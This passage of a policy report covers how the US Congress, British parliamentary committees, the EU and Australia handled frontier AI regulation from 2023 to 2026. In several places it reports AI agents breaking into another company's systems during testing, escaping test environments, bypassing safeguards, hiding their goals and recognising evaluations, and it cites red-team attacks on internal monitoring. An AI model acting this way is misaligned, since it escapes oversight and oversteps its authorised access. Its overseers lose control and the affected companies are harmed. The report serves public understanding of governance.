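In September 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, then the subcommittee's senior Republican, published an outline for a law under which an independent body would license developers of advanced models. The idea may have come from Altman or Marcus, but the outline does not show which. Congress never voted on the proposal.

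Meanwhile, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, convened nine closed AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023 to gather advice. Guests at the first included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and union leaders. When Schumer asked whether government should play a part in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand. Agreeing committed them to little, because the question did not mention any particular rule. Hawley stayed away and called the event a cocktail party for big technology companies. Schumer's bipartisan working group reported in May 2024 and recommended at least $32 billion in federal spending on AI and safeguards. Congress did little to follow up, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

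Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, this time to the Senate Commerce Committee. Republicans had won the Senate, and the new chair, Ted Cruz, had titled the hearing "Winning the AI Race". All four witnesses were executives: Altman, Brad Smith of Microsoft, and the heads of the chip designer AMD and of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. When Cruz asked how harmful a European-style system of prior government approval would be, Altman said it would be "disastrous". He supported a light federal framework and doubted that companies could comply with 50 sets of state rules.

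His two positions do not flatly contradict each other, since the licence proposed in 2023 was only for the most capable systems and Cruz had asked about something "heavy-handed". But tests that a model must pass before release are a kind of prior approval. The political risk had also changed. In 2023 a strict law seemed possible and companies had reason to help write it, but by 2025 the committee's chair was inviting them to argue against one.

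### The proposed ban on state AI laws

On 14 May 2025 the Republican-led House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. The clause was part of a budget bill that the Senate could pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. A week later, witnesses at a subcommittee hearing on AI regulation commented on the clause the committee had already approved. The House passed the bill the next day by 215 votes to 214.

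Supporters of the ban on state AI laws argued that a model is available across state borders as soon as a company releases it, and that a small firm cannot follow dozens of different laws. Opponents, among them state attorneys general and many Republican governors, replied that Congress had no federal rules to replace the state ones. Vehicle safety groups had made the same objection to pre-emption in 2017.

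Senate rules bar provisions that have little to do with the budget from budget bills, so Cruz rewrote the clause to make some federal broadband money depend on it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions and then abandoned it. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed removing the clause, and on 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. The ban had more support than the vote suggests, because Cruz and others who had wanted it voted to remove it once the compromise collapsed.

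The vote left the states free to act. In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the law as filling a void Congress had left. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

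### What the early hearings took for granted

Some of the thinking behind the 2025 hearing was already common in 2023. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied about 15 hours of testimony from six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then divided the testimony into passages of one to six lines and grouped them by theme, looking for beliefs about AI that the participants shared.

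The approach draws on Langdon Winner, the political scientist who testified on nanotechnology in 2003. Winner's 1980 essay on the politics of technology described a mechanical tomato harvester that eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs in California. Many people dismissed the farmworkers' complaints as hostility to progress, so the harm was never fairly considered. Leach looked for similar assumptions about AI.

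The paper gives two different counts of the witnesses. It states that 21 people testified, and also that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants. Its appendix lists 21:

| Leach's category | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry and another category | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia, with no technology industry label | 4 |
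| Media companies and trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

The figure of ten may date from before Leach added the sixth hearing. The first five had 17 witnesses, ten of them labelled as current technology industry. On the full list of 21, the industry's share is 38 per cent counting only the first row and 52 per cent including the second. Business was heavily represented, with at least 11 of the 21 witnesses working for companies or trade associations, compared with an average of about 17 per cent for all congressional hearings. None represented a trade union. The companies did not all want the same thing, however. Three of the eight industry witnesses spoke at the hearing on election deepfakes, and their firms sold tools for detecting fakes.

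Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators shared.

Senators and witnesses have said that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told the senators that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, though its current systems could not. Two months later, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among the "enormously productive uses" of AI without mentioning that qualification. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had called for a pause in AI development, estimated the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

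The second belief is that nobody can stop AI. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, said that the genie was out of the bottle. Blumenthal told another hearing that he did not expect a pause. Leach objects that this belief treats a choice by a few companies as inevitable, and so spares legislators from deciding whether to slow them down.

The third is national rivalry. Dally wanted Congress to protect the American lead, and Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party. When lawmakers see AI development as a contest between political systems, restricting American companies can look unpatriotic.

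Leach's quotations show that senators and executives shared beliefs, but not that the senators learned them from the executives. Senators sometimes expressed an idea first. For example, Senator Cory Booker used the image of the genie in May 2023, four months before Dally did. The paper also gives representative examples without counting how often each belief appeared, so a reader cannot tell how many senators held it.

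Leach is sceptical of AI itself, describing the models as systems that copy and predict and cannot learn or understand. Part of this description is now out of date, because models have since done things that copying alone would not achieve. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in December 2026 the National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to American cryptography, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had found weaknesses in encryption that people relied on. Leach's point about the hearings does not depend on this scepticism, because in 2023 the senators treated as settled what Altman had described only as possible.

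The subcommittee compelled no evidence in these hearings. The most revealing testimony came at the sixth hearing, in September 2024, from people who had left the companies. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. The senators had no documents to check his claim against, and no statute followed.

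### An intrusion changes the question

In March 2026 a Senate hearing was still about the uses of AI, and in April House members discussed AI at a roundtable, which is less formal than a hearing. That month Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the policy debate shifted remarkably, beginning with the announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing the risks to national security.

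In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI published its own investigation in late August. In the second week of September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that the companies were building something that might kill everyone.

Hawley, who now chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation on 10 September with a letter to Altman. The letter asked 16 questions and requested documents about the intrusion and OpenAI's internal policies, all by 1 October. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he called the company's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that its report had "redacted many important details". Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the access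 they needed to assess its models. An OpenAI spokesman told ABC News that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

The letter was a request, not a subpoena, so OpenAI could choose what to hand over, as Facebook had when senators wrote to it in 2021. But Hawley knew much better what to ask for than those senators had, because OpenAI had already admitted the intrusion and he could see from the redactions in its report where it was withholding information.

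Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, the day before the documents were due. One witness was Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had resigned from OpenAI, partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, and now runs a small research group, the AI Futures Project. In Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he argues that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to reach superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best people at everything, by automating AI research. The argument runs roughly as follows:

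1. AI already writes almost all the code at these companies, and they are training it to do the rest of the research.
2. Today's models sometimes pursue goals that nobody gave them and hide it. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion knew that they were outside their assigned task.
3. People are losing the means to notice. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing, and they are becoming good enough at hacking to cover their tracks.
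4. If such models run the research, they will build their successors, and people will depend on the models' own explanations of what is happening.

Kokotajlo put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent. He recommended much more transparency. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had been able to investigate only one of several incidents, with six days on OpenAI's premises. He also recommended moving computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that each company spends about half of its computing power on AI research and development, and suggested 10 per cent as an example of a lower share.

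Kokotajlo's testimony is more useful for deciding what senators should ask next than as evidence about the intrusion. He had left OpenAI two years before it happened and relied on published accounts, and the 2028 date is, as he said, a personal guess. But a committee can check the limits on METR's visit and could remedy them with a subpoena. Kokotajlo also proposed a way to test whether the companies were sincere. Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had all said that the industry should pace itself. He told the senators that progress towards automated research would visibly slow if the three men meant it.

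The chair had invited the head of OpenAI to suggest rules in 2023, but in 2026 the subcommittee began with a failure and asked what the company had left out of its account. Leach's second belief, that nobody can stop AI, was also losing influence, since senators had begun to write bills that assumed the government could.

### The bills of 2026

The main House bill began as an attempt to compromise on state laws. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Days earlier, Trump had signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework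 yet proposed but was harmful on balance because of its sweeping pre-emption.

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post, praised the speed. The bill's duties would grow with the size of the developer and would include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). On the same day Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill requiring developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

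Committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and signalled that the House would not act before the November elections. Trump called talk of AI taking over the world a hoax. Hawley and Blumenthal, still working together, wrote a letter pressing for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme to assess advanced AI, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Kennedy, who had asked Altman for plain English rules in 2023, was preparing a kill-switch bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Senators expected none of these proposals to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will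 introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Companies were also drafting legislation. In October, Politico published a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. This is one commentator's reading, though many safety advocates also criticised the draft. The leak gave outsiders a rare chance to compare a company's preferred text with the bills in Congress.

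By 4 December there were three main proposals. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, had introduced the MONITOR Act the day before. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues compared them:

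| | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before any release | Binding standards, which the Commerce Secretary can enforce by blocking a release |
| Republican sponsor | None | None | Maloy |

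All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR comes closest to the licence that Altman proposed in 2023 and opposed in 2025. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The White House had changed its position considerably since the summer, and its SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

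The SAFE AI draft is the strictest. It would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions that nobody intended. It would also let a federal centre require meaningful human oversight and limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the inputs used to develop them. In practice, the centre could forbid fully automated AI research. That power resembles Kokotajlo's second recommendation, and the sponsors published their outline seven weeks after he testified. The timing is weak evidence that he influenced them, because company heads had already been discussing pacing and Beyer said the sponsors were consulting many experts.

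The treatment of state laws changed most. The June draft would have suspended many of them, and in September Senate negotiators were still working on text to override them (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three December proposals would pre-empt a stronger state law. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah's own safeguards (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Companies that wanted one national rule in 2025 may now get a national minimum with stricter state rules on top.

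### The new Congress

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Their committee chairs will decide what to investigate and, with their party's votes, whom to subpoena. Hawley will lose his chair, so his investigation of OpenAI will continue with the same force only if a Democrat takes it up, which seems likely enough because Van Hollen was asking similar questions. Past changes of majority suggest that the new chairs will call more unions and fewer trade associations to testify. Nobody had yet subpoenaed an AI developer over the 2026 intrusions. The subpoenas that Hashim and colleagues thought likely in December were for Nvidia's board, over chips that reached China.

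Lieu has privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan AI select committee, according to Solender. Such a committee could bring together evidence now spread across panels on commerce, the judiciary, science and homeland security. But unless the House let it amend and approve bills, the committees that already have that power would still decide what reached the floor.

A Democratic Speaker could give an AI bill the House vote that Johnson did not. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills, and Trahan and Schiff will then be in the majority. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Republicans. They will also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act therefore matters more than one member's support usually does.

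Schiff wrote in September that Congress had failed on social media and "cannot fail here" (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*), much as Blumenthal had said in 2023. Even if Congress acted quickly, most of the measures in the SAFE AI draft would begin 18 months after the bill became law, though the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost at once. If the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would start in the summer of 2028, a few months before the date by which Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing the companies' research.

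## Parliaments outside the United States and frontier AI

The British Parliament has not passed a law on frontier AI either, although its committees have studied the subject since 2023 and two of them asked for legislation in the autumn of 2026. The European Union has such a law, and members of the European Parliament wrote part of it. In Australia, a Senate committee recommended one, but the government later decided against it.

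### Britain's two reports of 2024

In November 2023 the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed to let governments test new models before release. The government also founded the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, to do the testing. Within seven months of the summit, two parliamentary committees had criticised this arrangement for almost opposite reasons.

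The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* in February 2024. According to SCL, the committee thought the government had too narrow a view of AI safety and should pay more attention to economic opportunities and near-term harms. A government witness had partly conceded this, telling the inquiry that ministers should talk "with equal emphasis about safety and innovation" (UK Parliament).

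The peers also called regulatory capture a "real and growing" risk. Some developers keep their models closed while others publish them for anyone to download, and the peers saw each group seeking rules that favoured it. A strict licence for publishing models, for example, would hurt only the developers who publish. The committee wanted ministers to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy, and to tighten governance and transparency in the technology department and the Institute. It still supported compulsory tests for high-risk models.

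In May the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee worried that the Institute would struggle to get access to models in future because it could not compel developers to provide it, according to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The committee's evidence was second-hand. MPs cited Politico reports that the Institute had been unable to test some models before release, as Computer Weekly noted. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models, according to its press release.

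The committee accepted regulation through existing regulators for the time being, provided that ministers were ready to legislate quickly. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, had told the MPs that a law would be needed "eventually" but that a one-clause bill would be peculiar (UK Parliament).

The Lords and Commons committees disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. The peers feared that companies would write the rules, and the MPs feared that companies would ignore their promises. Both risks grow when a government relies on companies for information about their models.

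Labour won the election that July after promising "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, which was more than the MPs had asked for. In November the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year. When no bill appeared, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP now chairing the science committee, warned that ministers might be trying to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, found in October 2026 that ministers had still not introduced the promised law. They had also not used a power Parliament had given them to make some AI safety regulations, mainly about illegal AI-generated content.

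### The human rights committee and the superintelligence bill

The Institute's lack of power became a more urgent problem in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. On 4 September Onwurah asked the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what reporting duties applied to such incidents. In the same letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she wrote that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had a clear conflict of interest. He had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to go on chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research, much of it on AI. Onwurah did not allege that Clifford had passed on anything confidential, but asked what would prevent him from doing so.

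Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a new regulator. It had begun its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral sessions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), deals mostly with harms to people whom AI systems already judge or depict, such as prisoners profiled in ways that disadvantage ethnic minorities, workers flagged for discipline without good reason, and women and girls in sexualised deepfakes.

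The committee's main complaint was that developers can pass legal responsibility to the organisations that use their systems. If an employer buys software that picks out staff for disciplinary action, and the software is biased because of its training data, the employer may be held responsible even though only the developer could have found and fixed the cause. The committee wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and a ban on systems that infer people's emotions, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

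A single regulator would help people who do not know which existing body should hear their complaint. It would do less about a model that escapes from a test, because the committee designed its proposals around systems already in use and finished taking evidence before that summer's incidents.

The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, sought a different remedy for that danger. On 8 September he introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had used a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law, and few such bills pass without the government's help. Because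 a British ban would leave American and Chinese developers free to continue, the signatories also asked Burnham to seek an international agreement.

Ministers had not settled on an alternative. On 16 September, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

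### The order of witnesses on 13 October

Byrne's committee then held a hearing whose running order was part of its method. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) listed three panels, an hour apart, on the afternoon of 13 October:

| Start | Witnesses | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pm | Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler, Geoffrey Irving | Researchers, among them former company staff |
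| 3 pm | Lord Booth-Smith, Tom Duff Gordon, Owen Larter, Rob Sherman | Policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta |
| 4 pm | Henry de Zoete, Cat Little, Alexandra Jones | The director of the AI Security Institute and two senior civil servants |

Kokotajlo, who had testified to the US Senate two weeks earlier, told the MPs that he had felt pressure at OpenAI to "mince my words a bit" in public and that the company had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts. Adler described resistance at OpenAI to calling its technology dangerous, according to Koopman (2026) in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*.

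Committee members put this evidence to the companies straight away, and then questioned the officials. The sequence works as follows:

1. Former insiders describe what they saw, so members learn what to ask.
2. The companies answer in public the same afternoon, before they can agree on a polished reply.
3. Officials, having heard both accounts, have to explain whether the government could check them and what it intends to do.

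American senators went without the first step in August 2021, when they asked Facebook for research without knowing what it held. The last step may have been the most productive. Byrne said afterwards that senior officials had admitted the government had still not decided "how or when it will act" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). He also described "disarray among the tech giants" over which rules they would accept. Both accounts are summaries by Byrne, the committee's chair, who wanted legislation.

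The method has weaknesses. Former staff know a company as it was when they left, and Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024, acknowledged that its culture might have changed since. The companies sent policy staff, who may not know how a particular test went wrong, and the order of the panels gave the former staff no chance to challenge the companies' answers. No company had to produce documents. The process was still reasonably fair to the companies because the committee had published sample questions three weeks earlier, including whether they would accept compulsory reporting of deception by models and of failures of human control (UK Parliament).

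Four of the 11 witnesses came from companies, about twice the usual business share at Commons committees. None represented a union, consumer group or smaller AI company. People with relevant expertise also move between the groups that appeared on separate panels. Irving, on the opening panel, had been chief scientist of the Institute. Booth-Smith, speaking for Anthropic, had been chief of staff to Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the Institute.

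The next day the committee announced that the hearing had opened a long-term inquiry with no planned end. It will publish short reports as events require, put out a separate call for evidence for each topic, and check what happened to its recommendations, which few committees do systematically.

### The ten gaps

The committee published the inquiry's first report on 18 November, five weeks after the October hearing. It drew on that hearing, an April hearing about AI and the workforce, and a speech by the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. The committee has seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats.

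They presented regulation as a way to get more economic benefit from AI. The argument in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) has four steps:

1. AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but only if people and businesses use it widely.
2. They will not use it widely unless they trust it.
3. AI agents that broke out of test environments and bypassed safeguards have damaged that trust.
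4. Enforceable safeguards would restore it.

This argument answers ministers with their own reasoning. Narayan had told the human rights committee that Britain would capture the opportunity of AI "only if people adopt it with trust" (UK Parliament). The step from trust to adoption is the weakest, since billions of people use social media without trusting the companies that run it. A reader who rejects that step could still accept the safeguards, because the reason to stop a dangerous model does not depend on how many people use AI.

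The committee identified ten gaps in British law:

| Gap | What filling it would involve |
|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Defining harms and setting limits on risk |
| Access to models | A legal right for the state to examine them |
| Safety claims | Checks by someone independent of the developer |
| Internal use, training and containment | Controls on models that a company has not released |
| Evidence before release | Showing that a model is safe before the public gets it |
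| Incidents | Compulsory reporting |
| Power to stop | Authority to restrict or halt deployment |
| Irreversible release | Stronger safeguards for models that nobody can recall |
| Liability and redress | A way for injured people to obtain a remedy |
| Whistleblowers | Better protection for staff who speak out |

Several of these gaps exist because the Institute is not a regulator. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the Institute can access a model, that a company will disclose an incident, or that any action will follow when the two disagree about safety. In practice, a right of access would come first, because nobody can verify a claim about a model without examining it.

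The summer's events most clearly exposed the gap on internal use. OpenAI was still testing the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems, so a law that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered them.

"Irreversible release" refers to open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can run a copy that the developer cannot withdraw. The committee noted that Chinese companies increasingly publish their models' weights, and that cheap, easily adopted models could become widely embedded in the British economy.

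To fill the gaps, the MPs proposed combining five approaches: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. They acknowledged that each has limits on its own. Targeted laws miss dangers that nobody has foreseen. A general duty covers those dangers, as the duties in the Online Safety Act are meant to do, but developers cannot know exactly what it requires until a regulator or a court tells them. Rights and criminal penalties mostly take effect after the harm.

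The domestic measures are also limited because most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the committee accepted that they are beyond British jurisdiction. Ministers could keep a model off the British market, but they could not control how a company in California trains or uses it. The committee therefore opened a call for evidence on a global convention, which it wants Britain to pursue in 2027 as president of the G20, the group of major economies. By custom, the government should reply to the report by mid-January.

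### The Prime Minister's answers

Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee on 30 November, three days after an AI-enabled attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which had taken its online services offline as a precaution. The chairs who questioned him included Byrne, Onwurah and Sobel. According to the transcript, *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), Byrne asked about AI systems that were advancing faster than people could make them safe.

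Burnham answered by reading from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. Its staff believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He then set out four principles:

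- Control: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong, and intervene.
- Transparency: developers must share what they know about risks and report incidents rapidly.
- Independent verification: outside experts, possibly working inside the companies, should check how developers manage risk.
- AI for good: developers should keep powerful models in the hands of good actors and away from bad ones.

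Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, wrote that his committee's report had set out many of these principles two weeks earlier. The report and the principles overlap on incident reports and independent checks, but this is weak evidence that the report caused the change, because bills in Congress had also proposed both that summer. Burnham credited the Institute, other leaders and conversations with the companies, some of which had told him that intervention was needed.

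His principles are also not binding. He called them the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", whereas the committee wanted powers in British law, including the power to halt a deployment. The clearest change was in the government's tone. In September Narayan had written only of continuing to examine the options, but by November the Prime Minister was warning of a "dangerous tipping point", as Self (2026) reported in *Burnham*.

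The fourth principle would favour companies that keep their models closed, and Burnham said he had been talking directly to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, which does not publish its weights. The Lords had described this contest between open and closed developers in 2024. The principle may still be right, because nobody can recall a published model, but ministers have good reason to hear from open-weight developers before they make it a rule.

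### How general-purpose models entered the EU's AI Act

The European Parliament set up a 33-member special committee on artificial intelligence in June 2020, with no power to amend legislation. The full Parliament adopted the committee's final report in May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The report warned that Europe was falling behind in AI. It also recommended that the law should not always regulate AI as a technology, and that rules should be stricter for riskier uses.

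The committee cannot have caused the AI Act, because the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before the inquiry was half over. The Commission's draft already followed the same principle. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed strict duties on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. It left most other uses alone. A model that can write a poem, screen an applicant or plan a cyberattack has no single use, so it did not fit the scheme.

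National governments' negotiators were discussing general-purpose AI by late 2021, before the public had noticed the problem. Their common position of December 2022 came a week after ChatGPT appeared and left most of the details to later rules. The two parliamentary committees in charge of the bill then wrote duties for the developers of what they called foundation models, and the Parliament adopted them in June 2023. Dragoș Tudorache, who had chaired the special committee, led the work with Brando Benifei. The special committee may therefore have mattered most as training for one of the law's later negotiators.

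That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had AI companies that hoped to compete with American ones. The December 2023 compromise kept binding duties but divided them into two tiers. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although open-source developers have some exemptions. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model belongs in this tier if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

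The requirement to publish a summary of training data is the best evidence of the European Parliament's influence on the AI Act. The Parliament's text required a summary for copyrighted material, while the Commission's draft and the governments' position required none. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later.

Members of the European Parliament could refuse to pass the Act without this clause because the Commission had already introduced a bill. Westminster's select committees can propose such a clause, but British MPs have been waiting for a bill since 2024.

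### Australia's abandoned guardrails

Australia's Senate appointed a select committee on adopting AI in March 2024. The committee reported on 26 November that year and made 13 recommendations, the first of which was a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI across the economy. It also wanted the list of high-risk systems to explicitly include general-purpose models. Its chair, the Labor senator Tony Sheldon, complained that Amazon, Google and Meta had avoided direct questions about how they used Australians' data to train AI.

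The committee's report supported a plan that ministers were already considering. In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, had published proposals for ten mandatory guardrails, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping, and suggested that they might apply to general-purpose models.

Husic lost his post after the May 2025 election. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had shown where existing law fell short. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped the proposal for a separate guardrails law and chose to rely on existing laws and regulators and a new AI safety institute.

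The Senate committee that examined the social media age limit bill reported on the same day as the AI committee. Parliament passed the bill within days because both main party leaders wanted it. The AI committee had taken eight months, and its main recommendation lost its sponsor in government when the minister changed.

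## What the earlier cases imply for hearings on frontier AI

Democrats take over the committees of Congress on 3 January 2027, and in London Liam Byrne's business committee has an AI inquiry with no planned end. The earlier cases suggest five lessons for choosing questions, witnesses and documents, which both will soon have to do. Following these lessons would change what a committee knows when it makes a recommendation, but it will not get a bill a vote, which depends mostly on party leaders.

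### Five lessons

A committee should ask questions that law can answer. Members of the Warnock committee could not agree on when an embryo becomes a person, so they asked what licensed laboratories could do with embryos and until what day, and Parliament could write the answer into law. Similarly, a statute can settle whether outsiders must test an AI model before a company uses it, though it can't settle whether superintelligence would kill everyone. American committees also have a legal reason to choose such questions. Levin and Bean (2018) explain in *Defining Congressional Oversight and Measuring Its Effectiveness* that Supreme Court rulings require an investigation to serve a legitimate task of Congress.

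The best objection to this lesson is the one David Jones made to Warnock, that asking a practical question can settle a moral one without argument. A committee that asks how companies should test their most powerful models has assumed that companies should build them. The lesson holds if the committee's terms of reference leave room for a ban. The British government left room for one in 1989, when it offered peers two alternative clauses, one permitting embryo research and one prohibiting it.

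Legislators should not accept a voluntary scheme in place of a reporting duty. Defra's voluntary scheme for nanomaterials received eleven submissions in two years, whereas American regulators could penalise Cruise for leaving facts out of a crash report. Voluntary access has worked better in AI, however. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) describes a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers also found ways around unreleased safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had shown them. A legal duty might lead companies to share only what their lawyers consider the minimum.

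That is a good reason to keep voluntary testing, but the company still decides what outsiders see and when. Even California's SB 53 leaves developers some of this discretion. It requires them to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but does not specify what they must disclose about that use. The duty to disclose should cover facts that a company would rather withhold, starting with incidents.

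Committees should also admit evidence beyond technical risk. English Nature was concerned about how farmers would spray GM crops, and a dispute over injured passengers' right to sue helped stop the American vehicle bill. Neither Richard Blumenthal's six AI hearings nor Byrne's October session heard from a trade union. But New Zealand's Royal Commission admitted almost everything, and companies have made no commercial use of its compromise. A committee can avoid that result by admitting wider evidence only where it bears on the proposed rule, such as a rule on who pays for damage or whom an employee can safely tell about a danger.

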